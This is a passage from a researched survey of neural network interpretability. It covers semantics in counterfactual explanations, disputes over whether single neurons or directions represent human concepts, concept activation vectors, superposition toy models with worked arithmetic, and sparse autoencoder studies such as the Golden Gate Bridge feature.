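Browne and Swift concluded that the difference lies in what the altered numbers stand for, writing that "there can be no explanation without semantics". People know what income is. Even a counterfactual that changed the applicant's race or age would explain the refusal, although it would also give her a reason to reject it. The redness of one pixel is not a reason for anything, and the things a person would mention in a photograph of a car, such as its wheels, are spread over many pixels in a pattern that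 differs between pictures. A better search method would not help, because its answer would still be a set of changes to individual pixels.

One solution is to give networks only inputs that people understand, as the bank does. But networks would then lose the ability to learn from raw data, which LeCun and colleagues had called their key advantage. The alternative is to find the semantics in the hidden layers. Browne and Swift imagined such an explanation, in which a network labels a picture "building" because neuron 41435, which generally activates for hubcaps, has an activation of 0.32. If its activation had been 0.87, the label would have been "car".

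This invented explanation works only if the neuron meets both of Freiesleben's conditions, coactivation and functional role. It would work equally well with a direction in place of neuron 41435, so the argument does not depend on the neuron claim. But the argument does require more than the concept claim, which would be true even if a network had learned what hubcaps are but stored the knowledge in a form nobody could locate. In that case, nobody could give this explanation.

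Browne and Swift thought the evidence for interpretable neurons was promising but thin. Olah and colleagues had found a neuron that responded to golf balls, tennis balls and footballs, which is close to the ordinary category "sports ball". But they had also found one that responded to cats, foxes and cars, and others with no discernible meaning. Browne and Swift judged that neurons with clear meanings were the exception. They acknowledged that directions in activation space might be easier to interpret than single neurons, but pointed out that there are essentially infinitely many directions to search.

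### Are they really the same thing?

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, disputed that the two are equivalent. He asked readers to imagine a network that classifies every image correctly. Given a picture of a 3, a search for a counterfactual could still find a similar picture that the network classifies as a 9, but that picture would really show a 9. Such a network has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, because an adversarial example must be misclassified and a counterfactual need not be.

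A smaller difference, he added, is that a counterfactual has to be the closest alternative to the original, because a more distant one can mislead. Suppose a higher salary alone would have secured a loan, but the search returns an application that both raises the salary and changes the applicant's gender from female to male. She would wrongly conclude that her gender had counted against her. An attacker does not need the closest alternative, and adversarial examples further from the original often work better on other networks.

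Freiesleben also explained why the same search mostly produces mistakes when the inputs are images. The training photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel patterns, and photographs of different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with a different label is therefore likely to be unlike anything in the training data, and the network's answers on such inputs are unreliable. Loan applications have far fewer variables, which depend on one another in simpler ways.

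His definition works well for handwritten digits, where people can say which answer is right. It is harder to apply to a network's loan decisions because, as Browne and Swift noted, there is no independent fact to check them against. Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples also overlap considerably in their mathematics. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identified conditions under which methods for generating the two are equivalent, and derived upper bounds on how far apart their solutions can be.

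Freiesleben's examples also test the claim about semantics. In one, an applicant obtains a loan by falsely reporting two more pets than she owns. The number of pets is as easy to understand as income, so meaningful inputs do not prevent adversarial examples. But this is compatible with what Browne and Swift said about explanation. If someone told the applicant that two more pets would have changed the decision, she would learn why the bank had refused her and that its rule was bad.

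Another of Freiesleben's examples fits their argument less well. Researchers had generated counterfactual images of handwritten digits, from which a person can tell that the network relies on a line at the lower left to distinguish a five from a six. The search changed only pixels, and nobody had found a line-detecting neuron, but the viewer recognised the change as a line. People can therefore sometimes supply the meaning themselves, provided the method keeps the altered image realistic, which is easier with digits than with street scenes. Freiesleben still agreed that the difference between counterfactuals and adversarial examples is "semantic in nature".

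### Had researchers abandoned the idea?

Browne and Swift wrote that important early papers presumed that networks discover their own semantics, but that researchers in general seemed to have "quietly abandoned" the idea. They cited Bengio and LeCun and colleagues for the presumption, but cited nothing to show that researchers had abandoned it. Their review also included recent work by people who were still looking for meaningful neurons.

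Some of those people had described the situation differently nine months earlier. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) wrote that the community was "divided": many researchers took it as almost trivial that meaningful neurons exist, while many others were deeply sceptical and thought the reported cases were mistakes. The journal Distill introduced the series containing the essay by recalling the "original narrative of deep learning", in which each neuron builds more abstract features from those in the layer before. It acknowledged "some skepticism" in recent years and asked what would happen if researchers took the narrative seriously.

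These remarks partly support Browne and Swift. Defenders of meaningful neurons had also noticed a retreat, and Olah and colleagues said that only part of the disagreement appeared in the literature, so scepticism could well have spread without being much discussed in print. They thought some of it came from careless reading. Papers on texture and imperceptible patterns were often nuanced, but journalists had embraced stronger versions of their claims, and many people came to believe that networks understand only texture. Researchers also lacked the words to distinguish an object detector from a detector of a texture that usually accompanies the object.

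*Curve Detectors*, a companion article, tried to make the disagreement more precise by studying neurons for curves. These were an intermediate case, because almost everyone accepted that networks contain neurons for edges, while many doubted that they contain neurons for ears or faces. The article separated several things that "this neuron detects curves" might mean: that curves themselves cause the activation, that the neuron responds to many kinds of curves, and that it responds to nothing else.

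Nick Cammarata tested one such neuron by sorting more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated it. Strong activations came reliably from curves, but most of the time the neuron was silent or only weakly active. Weighted by strength, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its activation. The article attributes the rest to noisy images and to faint curves that Cammarata had missed. These results are good evidence that a strong activation indicates a curve, but weaker evidence that the neuron responds only to curves.

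Bau and colleagues also defended meaningful neurons in September 2020, calling the discovery of meaningful abstractions one of the main goals of deep learning. In their scene network, the neurons that mattered to many classes matched human concepts better than those that mattered to one class or none. This suggests that a network may develop such neurons because a detector for trees or snow helps it recognise many kinds of place.

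The word "abandoned" is therefore too strong for 2020, when researchers disagreed about the presumption and some of the most visible work was meant to show that it was correct.

### The opposite complaint

Freiesleben wrote in his 2023 chapter that the machine learning community seemed to him "too convinced of the narrative to really drop it". He thought people wanted to believe that networks are logical machines built out of concepts and would become transparent if one looked closely enough. He worried that this belief encouraged researchers to find what they expected. It could also harm users, because some methods already gave them explanations that assumed neurons represent human concepts.

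He did not think the whole narrative was false. To show how many ways a network can succeed, he described a classifier that tells sweaters from shoes. It might use the shape that defines each class, or other cues that people also use, such as shoelaces. It might use a fine texture typical of sweaters but ignored by people, or an accident of the dataset, such as the background colour.

Freiesleben argued that transfer learning shows that networks do not learn only accidental features of their training data. Engineers can adapt a network trained on one task to another, often with little new data and excellent results. This would not work if the network's features were peculiar to the original dataset. But a feature can be general without matching a human concept, as the sweater texture shows. He speculated that the useful concepts people do not use probably far outnumber the ones they do.

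He asked researchers to state hypotheses that an experiment could refute. He would accept that a network represents human concepts if someone showed him that its individual neurons met both of his conditions.

Freiesleben's judgement of what the field believed is also an impression, supported by prominent examples rather than a survey. Other papers suggest that he was right about at least some researchers. In *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps*, D'Aquin (2023) started from the expectation that a network facing a sufficiently complex task will learn relevant abstractions as a side effect, and cited neurons that match visual concepts as confirmation. By 2025, researchers had widened the search for meaningful parts instead of giving it up. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) considers meanings for single neurons, for directions and for features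 extracted by sparse autoencoders.

### Different communities, different claims

Part of the disagreement probably arose because the critics were discussing different groups of researchers. Browne and Swift were writing about explainable AI, the field that tries to make automated decisions understandable to users and engineers. Many of its methods assume nothing about hidden neurons. Counterfactual explanations work from inputs and outputs alone, and so can saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input that most affected the answer. Researchers who use such methods may never need to ask whether neurons have meanings. Freiesleben, by contrast, drew many of his examples from people who study neurons directly, such as Olah and Bau.

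Davies and Khakzar describe a similar split, comparing methods that explain only a network's behaviour to behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied stimulus and response without reference to mental states. They think most deep learning research still assumes it is enough to study behaviour. On their account, researchers began studying saliency and individual neurons at about the same time, but explanations of behaviour attracted more attention while most networks were classifiers. As large general-purpose models spread, interest moved towards internal representations and algorithms, the subject of mechanistic interpretability. If so, the apparent abandonment in 2020 was partly a lack of attention to networks' internals, and much of that attention had returned by 2023.

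This explanation is incomplete, because Browne and Swift and Freiesleben all meant to describe more than one specialism. Browne and Swift wrote about "the community as a whole", and Freiesleben about large parts of machine learning. Browne and Swift also asked whether a hidden unit correlates with an English concept, without treating whether the network has learned that concept as a separate question. Freiesleben did separate the two questions, and his strongest doubts concerned single neurons. A researcher who gave up on single neurons after reading Morcos and colleagues, but still thought that networks learn about wheels and faces, would fit both descriptions of the field.

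### Abstraction and concept proxies

Philosophers were meanwhile asking what it takes for a network to have a concept. Cameron Buckner argued in 2018 that convolutional networks illustrate how a mind could derive abstract categories from experience, an old problem for empiricist philosophy, through a process he called "transformational abstraction". As Freiesleben points out, Buckner did not say whether the resulting abstractions are human concepts or whether single neurons hold them. His position therefore supports neither the neuron claim nor, strictly, the concept claim.

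Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, was more cautious. He adopted a modest account of concepts on which some animals have them. For example, a parrot called Alex could say whether two objects had the same colour or shape, even when he had never seen them before. This suggests that Alex had a small set of connected concepts he could combine in new ways. Boge doubted that networks have anything so flexible, and proposed that they instead develop functional concept proxies. A proxy plays the same causal role as a concept in one set of tasks, but fails to do so in some task outside that set.

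His evidence that proxies exist includes the tree neurons of Bau and colleagues, whose removal took trees out of generated pictures, and two experiments from physics. In one, researchers trained a network called SciNet to predict a pendulum's position from its earlier positions, passing all the information through a layer of three neurons. One neuron's activation tracked the pendulum's damping and another tracked the spring constant in its equation, though nobody had given the network either quantity. The third neuron was barely active. Like Hinton's family-tree network, SciNet had a very narrow layer and few things to learn, conditions that favour one neuron per concept.

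The other experiment used simulated particle collisions. Physicists reweighted the data so that the mass of a hypothetical particle no longer distinguished events containing it from other events. In one version of the simulation, a network that had been detecting the particle then did no better than guessing. Its success had therefore depended on information about mass, but this does not show that any part of the network represented mass.

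Boge used the network's mistakes to argue that these are only proxies. Bau and colleagues had found neurons in their image generator that produced flaws, such as greyish-violet smudges, and switching those neurons off improved the pictures. Boge argued that a person would never learn a connection between beds and smudges, and that a network to which both are equally meaningful has probably learned only correlations between pixels. But the experiment showed only that some neurons cause smudges, and Boge's suggestion that the network links smudges to beds is a conjecture. Adversarial examples are better evidence for him, since a parrot that recognised a yellow ellipse as round but failed when its shade changed slightly would not seem to have grasped roundness.

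Boge's conclusion conflicts with the concept claim less than it appears to. He denies that networks have concepts in the way a person or a parrot does, partly because their representations lack the right connections to one another. But he accepts that parts of a network can match a human concept and serve the same function within a range of tasks. That is close to what Freiesleben means by representation, which he explicitly distinguishes from mental representation, so a network could have learned semantics without understanding anything.

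### Patterns that people have no concept for

Buckner and Boge both took seriously the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that networks use predictive patterns people cannot see. Buckner argued in 2020 that some of these patterns may be artefacts and others real regularities that only non-human processing can detect. Any such regularities could bear on the question of natural kinds, the categories that exist in nature regardless of people's purposes. Boge read Buckner as seeing this more as an opportunity for science than as a problem.

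Boge named a problem after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to subtle cues from its trainer. Networks often behave in a similar way. One learned to play a pinball video game better than people by nudging the virtual table and hardly using the flippers, which would soon end the game on a real machine. In Boge's "Actually Smart Hans Problem", the network instead finds a real pattern that also holds for new data, but no scientist has the concept needed to understand it. Researchers could identify SciNet's two neurons because they already knew which quantities to compare them with. In a field where nobody yet has the right concepts, such neurons might look meaningless.

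This possibility limits what a failed search for interpretable neurons can show. A neuron that matches nothing in a list of human concepts may be useless, combine several concepts, or track something real that has no name. The network would have more semantics than its investigators could find only in the last two cases, and only the second case would support the claim that it has learned human concepts.

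### Räz and the methods for finding concepts

The philosopher Tim Räz assessed the search itself more favourably in 2023. According to Freiesleben, Räz examined Network Dissection, activation maximisation and testing with concept activation vectors. He found that they provide compelling evidence that individual units represent concepts, but he wanted researchers to develop more methods and use several together. He was aware of the weaknesses, including people's tendency to see what they expect in the images that activation maximisation produces. A set of example pictures can also contain more than one concept. If basketballs are the only orange objects in the set, a method that seems to have found "basketball" may have found "orange".

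Freiesleben read much the same evidence and came to the opposite view about single units. Both sides agreed that each method has flaws, so they disagreed largely about how much evidence several flawed methods provide together. Combining methods helps when their errors are different. Neither activation maximisation nor Network Dissection tests what the rest of the network does with a neuron's output, so agreement between them does not answer Freiesleben's main objection. Concept activation vectors do test whether a concept affects the network's predictions. But each vector is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, usually involving many neurons, so a successful test supports a claim about that direction, not about individual units.

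## The move from neurons to directions (2018–2024)

Most of the evidence against individual neurons representing concepts left open whether directions in activation space do. From 2018 onwards, researchers increasingly presumed that directions represent concepts, as they had earlier presumed of neurons. At first they looked for directions that matched concepts they had chosen in advance. By 2024 they were training a second model to identify candidate directions, and had extracted millions of candidate features from a commercial language model.

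### Directions for chosen concepts

Bau and colleagues had compared neurons only with random directions, not with well-chosen ones. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, described a way to choose one, which they presented at a conference in 2018. Their method finds a direction for "striped" in four steps:

1. Collect photographs of striped things, and random photographs for comparison.
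2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. This places a flat boundary between them in activation space.
4. Take the direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

Kim and colleagues called the result a concept activation vector. To find out whether a network's answers depend on it, they calculated

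S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's vector of activations on image x, h is the score the rest of the network gives a class such as "zebra", and v is the concept activation vector, scaled to length one. The gradient ∇h measures how quickly the score changes with each activation. If S(x) is positive, moving the activations slightly in the striped direction would raise the zebra score. The final result is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. In Freiesleben's terms, the classifier tests coactivation and S(x) tests functional role, although only for very small changes.

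Even a meaningless set of photographs produces a vector, because a classifier can usually find some boundary. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random photographs for comparison. They kept a concept only if its average result differed significantly from 0.5, the value they would expect if it had no consistent effect. For zebras, this test kept "striped" but removed "dotted", which had seemed important in one layer of GoogLeNet, an image network.

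Other results matched common sense, such as the importance of red for fire engines. Thirty pictures of each concept were enough to show that arms mattered for dumbbells, presumably because the photographs often show someone holding the dumbbell. The concept "female" mattered for aprons. None of these concepts were among the network's training labels, so the results support the claim that networks learn some human concepts without being taught them.

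In a more controlled experiment, Kim and colleagues checked concept vectors against an approximate known answer. They wrote captions such as "cab" onto photographs of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, and trained four networks on them, each with a different share of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions, expecting any network that had relied on the captions to do badly. By this measure, all the networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but some relied on the caption for cucumbers. The concept vector results closely matched this pattern. When fifty people judged from saliency maps instead, they identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

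The vectors are less reliable evidence of exactly which concept a network has learned. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to the vector for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest. The vector had captured something that often appears with chief executives in photographs. The method also tests only concepts that a researcher thinks of, so it cannot list what else a layer represents. Even when a vector tracks a concept well, a single neuron might track it equally well.

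### Three claims and two troubling cases

In *Zoom In*, their 2020 essay, Olah and colleagues made directions part of a general theory of networks. They put forward three claims, which they described as speculative:

- Features are the fundamental units of networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can rigorously study and understand them.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand.
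- Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

Although the theory was about directions, most of the evidence came from single neurons, which Olah and colleagues usually found the most helpful directions to study. They worked mainly on InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). By reading its weights, they found that one neuron detected cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. They also set all the weights of curve-detecting neurons by hand, following their explanation of how those neurons work, and the result behaved much like the original. This is stronger evidence than a set of the images that activate a neuron most, because it tests how the neurons work as well as what they respond to. Olah and colleagues described their evidence that features recur across networks as anecdotal.

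One neuron that did not fit a theory of one concept per neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images computed to activate it contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which suggested to Olah and colleagues that it was not detecting something cats and cars share. They called such neurons polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make circuits much harder to read, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the weight between them could stand for any of 25 relationships.

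The other case involved the car neuron built from wheels and windows. Its output went to a number of neurons in the next layer that seemed mainly to detect dogs, although Olah and colleagues had expected another car neuron there. They inferred that the network had a clean car detector and then spread the car feature across the dog neurons to save space, and they called this superposition. Later layers could still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appeared in the same place.

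On this reading, the later layer still had a direction for "car" but no neuron dedicated to it. This was a conjecture, since the essay showed only one such circuit and did not demonstrate that later neurons recovered the car from the mixture. In the 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that he and Olah had misread these cases. But in 2020, superposition was an attractive explanation of how networks could be full of human concepts while many of their neurons made no sense.

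### Why a network might use directions

Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, set out the theory more fully in 2022. They began with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions. If several features are present, a layer's activations are the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. In a well-known example from word vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

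Researchers had a practical reason to expect networks to represent features as directions. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so it can pick out a feature in one step if the feature is a direction. Recovering a feature stored in a more complicated form would usually take several layers.

The layer affects whether we should expect those directions to match single neurons. Training somewhat favors features that line up with neurons where each activation passes through a fixed function such as g, but not in word vectors or in the 768 numbers that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined in BERT. Elhage and colleagues therefore thought the question of whether a neuron is interpretable made sense only in layers with such a function.

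Superposition works against this incentive. A space with n dimensions can hold only n directions that are all at right angles to one another, but the number that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network could therefore store many more features than it has neurons if it can tolerate interference, meaning that one active feature makes others look slightly active. When most features are rare, as whiskers are in photographs, two features that interfere will rarely be present together.

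### The toy model

To find out whether training can produce superposition, Elhage and colleagues built networks small enough to analyse completely. The input x is a list of n made-up features. Each is absent, with the value 0, in a fixed share of inputs, which they called its sparsity. Otherwise it has a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

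h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU, the common choice of g, turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of W is the direction for one feature in the compressed layer, and b is a list of constants called biases. The loss is the sum of the squared errors in x′, with more weight on features that the researchers had defined as more important.

Without ReLU, the best such network simply keeps the m most important features. Elhage and colleagues explained this with a formula in which Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and Wᵢ is its direction:

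loss ∼ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The sum on the left falls as the network represents more features. The sum on the right, which measures interference, rises whenever two directions are not at right angles. In a network without ReLU, the benefit of an extra feature never outweighs the interference.

ReLU reduces the error caused by interference between features. If an active feature pushes the output for an inactive one below zero, ReLU sets that output to zero, which is the correct value. A negative bias can also cancel small amounts of positive interference.

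The networks behaved very differently depending on how often features were present. With five features and m = 2, a network trained on features that were always present kept only the two most important, in directions at right angles to each other. At 80% sparsity, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

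### A worked example: five features in two dimensions

The arithmetic is easiest to follow if each feature is either on (1) or off (0). Place five directions 72 degrees apart, each with a squared length of 1.447, and set every bias to −0.447. Multiplying 1.447 by the cosine of the angle between two directions gives the effect of one feature on the output for another:

- On its own output: 1.447
- On each of its two neighbours, 72 degrees away: 0.447
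- On each of the other two, 144 degrees away: −1.171

When only one feature is on, the network reconstructs all five feature values exactly from two numbers. The active feature's output is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. Each of its two neighbours gets 0.447 − 0.447 = 0, and the other two get negative sums, which ReLU turns into zero.

This fails when two features are on. If they are neighbours, each adds 0.447 to the other, so both come out as 1.447 instead of 1. If they are not neighbours, each gets 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 = −0.171, which ReLU turns into zero. The feature between them is off, but it gets 0.447 + 0.447 − 0.447 = 0.447.

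| Features on | Output for those features | Output for the others |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0 |
| Two neighbours | 1.447 each | 0 |
| Two that are not neighbours | 0 each | 0.447 for the one between them, 0 for the rest |

Whether the pentagon is a good code therefore depends on how often features are on together. If each feature is on in half of inputs, independently of the others, two or more of the five will be on in 81% of inputs. That share falls to 8% if each feature is on in a tenth of inputs, and to 0.1% if each is on in a hundredth.

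The example also shows what superposition would look like to someone studying single neurons. Suppose one of the five directions lies along the axis for the first of the two compressed numbers. That number is 1.203 when the aligned feature is on, and 0.372 when either neighbouring feature is on. A researcher would see a unit that responds strongly to one feature and weakly to two others, possibly unrelated to it. The neuron claim fails for most of these features, even though they all have directions.

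### Sudden changes

Elhage and colleagues mapped when superposition occurs in the smallest possible case, where a network compresses two features into one number. The network can keep one feature and ignore the other, which gives W = [1, 0] or W = [0, 1]. Or it can store both in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1], but then they cancel out when both are fully present. The researchers varied how common both features were and made the extra feature between a tenth and ten times as important as the other. They trained ten networks at each setting.

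The best solution changed abruptly as the settings varied, which Elhage and colleagues compared to a phase change in physics, such as water freezing. They explained this by calculating the loss of each solution directly. As the settings change, one solution's loss rises above another's, and the best weights switch to the arrangement with the lower loss.

In the toy model, a feature can therefore have a dimension to itself, share one, or be left out, depending on how common and how important it is. If real networks work the same way, a single network should have some neurons with clear meanings and others with none. That would explain both the bed and curve neurons and the failed searches.

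But Elhage and colleagues had built the features into the data, made them rare and given the network more of them than it had dimensions. The experiment shows that training can produce superposition under those conditions, but not that photographs or text consist of such features, or that real networks store them this way. The researchers said it was "very unclear" how far the results would generalise, and thought the neat geometric shapes were probably due in part to the toy model.

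Elhage and colleagues also found it hard to define a feature. They had in mind a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. Under that definition, the claim that individual neurons correspond to features would hold only in networks larger than real ones. They suggested that a trained network may be a noisy imitation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

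### How a sparse autoencoder looks for features

If superposition hides the features, researchers need a way to recover them from the activations without knowing in advance what they are. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explains that this might be possible because superposition helps a network only if few features are active at once. Researchers can therefore look for a set of directions such that, on any given input, a few of them add up to a layer's activations.

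A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns such a set. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one that works as follows. For a vector of activations x, it calculates how active each of its F features is, and then rebuilds x from them:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)
x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_F(x)d_F

The weights wᵢ and the constant cᵢ determine when feature i is active, dᵢ is its direction, with length one, and b is a constant vector. F is usually much larger than the number of neurons. Training adjusts the SAE, but not the network under study, to minimise the average of

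‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_F(x))

The squared term measures the error in the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. The other term penalizes each active feature in proportion to its activation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The pentagon shows why this can work. When only the feature at 72 degrees is on, the two compressed numbers are 0.372 and 1.144. Describing that point along the two axes takes a total activation of 0.372 + 1.144 = 1.516. An SAE that has learned the pentagon's directions can describe it with a single feature active at 1.203, which is a smaller total. But if two features that are not neighbours are on, their sum points exactly along the direction between them, so the description with the smallest total activation uses a feature that is off. The method depends on such coincidences being rare.

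The SAE method also assumes that features are directions. An SAE can only describe activations as sums of directions, so it will return thousands of them whether or not the network represents features that way. Showing that these directions reflect how the network works takes further tests, such as checking whether people can interpret them and whether changing them has the expected effect.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

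Bricken and colleagues had first tried to avoid polysemantic neurons by training language models without superposition, going as far as allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic, and the researchers worked out why in a simple case.

Suppose a text contains four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own word. A network has to predict that word using a single neuron that either fires or does not. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron with two meanings, even if A and B have nothing in common.

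A single neuron has only one direction, so this is not superposition, and no sparse autoencoder could recover "A" from that neuron's activation. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weaker evidence of superposition than one might infer from the toy model.

### Features compared with neurons

Language models seemed to have especially few neurons with clear meanings. Earlier in 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had tried to explain neurons automatically by having a language model read text that activated a neuron and write a description. A model then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the score depended on how closely the predictions matched. According to Cammarata, who started the project, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. Huang and colleagues tested neuron descriptions from this project, and as in their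 tests, a low score in the project itself may only reflect a bad description.

Bricken and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features in a very small language model. It was a transformer, the design behind most modern language models, with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs of different sizes on 8 billion activation vectors and mostly studied one with 4,096 features.

One feature responded to Arabic script, which accounted for only 0.13% of the tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25% at the weakest activations to 98% at strong ones. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. An SAE trained on a second copy of the model with different random starting weights contained a very similar feature.

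No single neuron matched the Arabic script feature. Bricken and colleagues searched the top 20 examples for every neuron and found Arabic script only once. The neuron that correlated best with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages. At least 27 neurons contributed noticeably to the feature's direction. This is a good example of a direction that meets both of Freiesleben's conditions fairly well when no neuron does.

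They had chosen that feature because it was easy to test, so they also scored a wider sample. One of them, Adam Jermyn, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activations instead of only the strongest, which avoids the problem Gale and colleagues had found with the Monarch butterfly neuron. The rubric covered his confidence in an explanation, how well the examples fitted it and whether the effects on the model's predictions made sense. Language models carried out similar tests on a larger scale.

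| Test | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Median score on the rubric (maximum 14) | 0 | 12 |
| Picking out words that the neuron or feature makes more likely (guessing: 50%) | 58% | 74% |

A score of 0 meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis. He scored different ranges of a feature's activation separately, and the median of 12 was for these ranges. He found the stronger ranges more consistent than the weaker ones.

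The results support the direction claim over the neuron claim, at least for the one very small model tested. But only one person, who was one of the researchers, did the rating. The model's only layer of neurons also feeds almost directly into the scores for the next word, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that this makes features more likely to be directions.

To test whether the features came from the model or only from patterns in the text, they also shuffled the model's weights at random and trained an SAE on the result. This SAE found many features for single tokens, such as "file", but they could make little sense of the others. Training had therefore given the activations a richer structure than the text alone would have produced. The original SAE also learned only from activations, not from how the rest of the model used them. Its feature for Arabic text nevertheless made Arabic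 words more likely, which was evidence about the model rather than a product of the method.

It was less certain how much of the layer the features explained. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them, the model kept 79% of the benefit that the layer provides. An SAE with 131,072 features raised this to 94.5%. Larger SAEs also divided features more finely. The smallest had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer files as text, and the one with 4,096 features had three. A larger one had more than a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematical writing. People can recognise these contexts, but few would consider "the" in mathematics a separate concept. It was unclear which size of SAE, if any, gave the model's own features. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models really consist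 of features or whether features are just a convenient description. Researchers later tested this question more directly.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. They stated that the approach assumed that networks represent concepts as directions and use superposition to store more concepts than they have dimensions. The experiment tested whether SAEs built on these two hypotheses gave useful results in a large model, but it did not compare the hypotheses with rival ones.

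They trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on activations from the residual stream in the middle of the model, rather than on the outputs of neurons. The residual stream is a running vector that each layer reads and adds to. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens.

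The best-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active on descriptions of the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had learned only from text. Like the Spider-Man neuron in CLIP, it therefore could not depend on the form of a particular word. Another feature responded to errors in computer code. It was active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages and on an attempt to divide by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence.

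The researchers tested what the features do by holding them at chosen values while the model wrote, a method they called steering. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that holding the bridge feature at ten times its highest natural value made the model identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Holding a feature for transport infrastructure at five times its highest value made the model mention a bridge when it otherwise would not have. Anthropic briefly offered the public a version with the bridge feature turned up. The software developer Willison writes in *Golden Gate Claude* that this version's first suggestion for a pet pelican's name was "Golden Gate".

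The steering tests are good evidence that these directions can affect the model's output in the way their names suggest. They are weaker evidence of what the features do in ordinary use, where activations never reach five or ten times the natural maximum. Removing a feature is a better test of its ordinary role. A reply to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique that appeared soon after the paper, cites one such test, in which the model predicted that faulty code would run normally once the code-error feature was removed.

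The critique objects to naming features after the examples that activate them most. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features by how well they fitted the feature's description. Strong activations fitted well and weak ones often did not. The critic read the graph as showing that fewer than 10% of the bridge feature's activations were strong enough for the name to fit. Templeton and colleagues thought this mattered little because the strongest activations affect the model most. That is a reasonable defence of the name, but anyone who used the feature as a detector would get many false alarms unless they set a high threshold, a problem that had also affected neurons.

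The critique also questions how much the features differed from neurons. Anthropic's researchers found that for 82% of a sample of features, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, and they concluded that most features had no closely matching neuron. The critic replied that 0.3 is far above chance, since correlations in simulated random data stayed below 0.02. Both observations can be correct, because a neuron with a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in the feature. It may contribute to the feature, but nobody could identify the concept from that neuron alone.

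By then many researchers who studied network internals no longer treated the neuron as the natural unit. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers from companies, universities and non-profit groups, calls it "naive" to divide a network into parts such as individual neurons, mainly because of polysemantic neurons. It also notes that Hinton had suggested as early as 1981 that a network's representations need not line up with its neurons.

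## Whether extracted features belong to the network (2024–2026)

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) return directions for almost any activations, so the network may not use a feature even if people can name it. The feature might reflect patterns in the text or the random values the SAE started training with. From 2024 to 2026, researchers tested these possibilities and found that the usual ways of scoring SAEs performed poorly. The results cast less doubt on the claim that directions represent concepts, because researchers assumed it in many of the tests.

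### Recovering features that are known to exist

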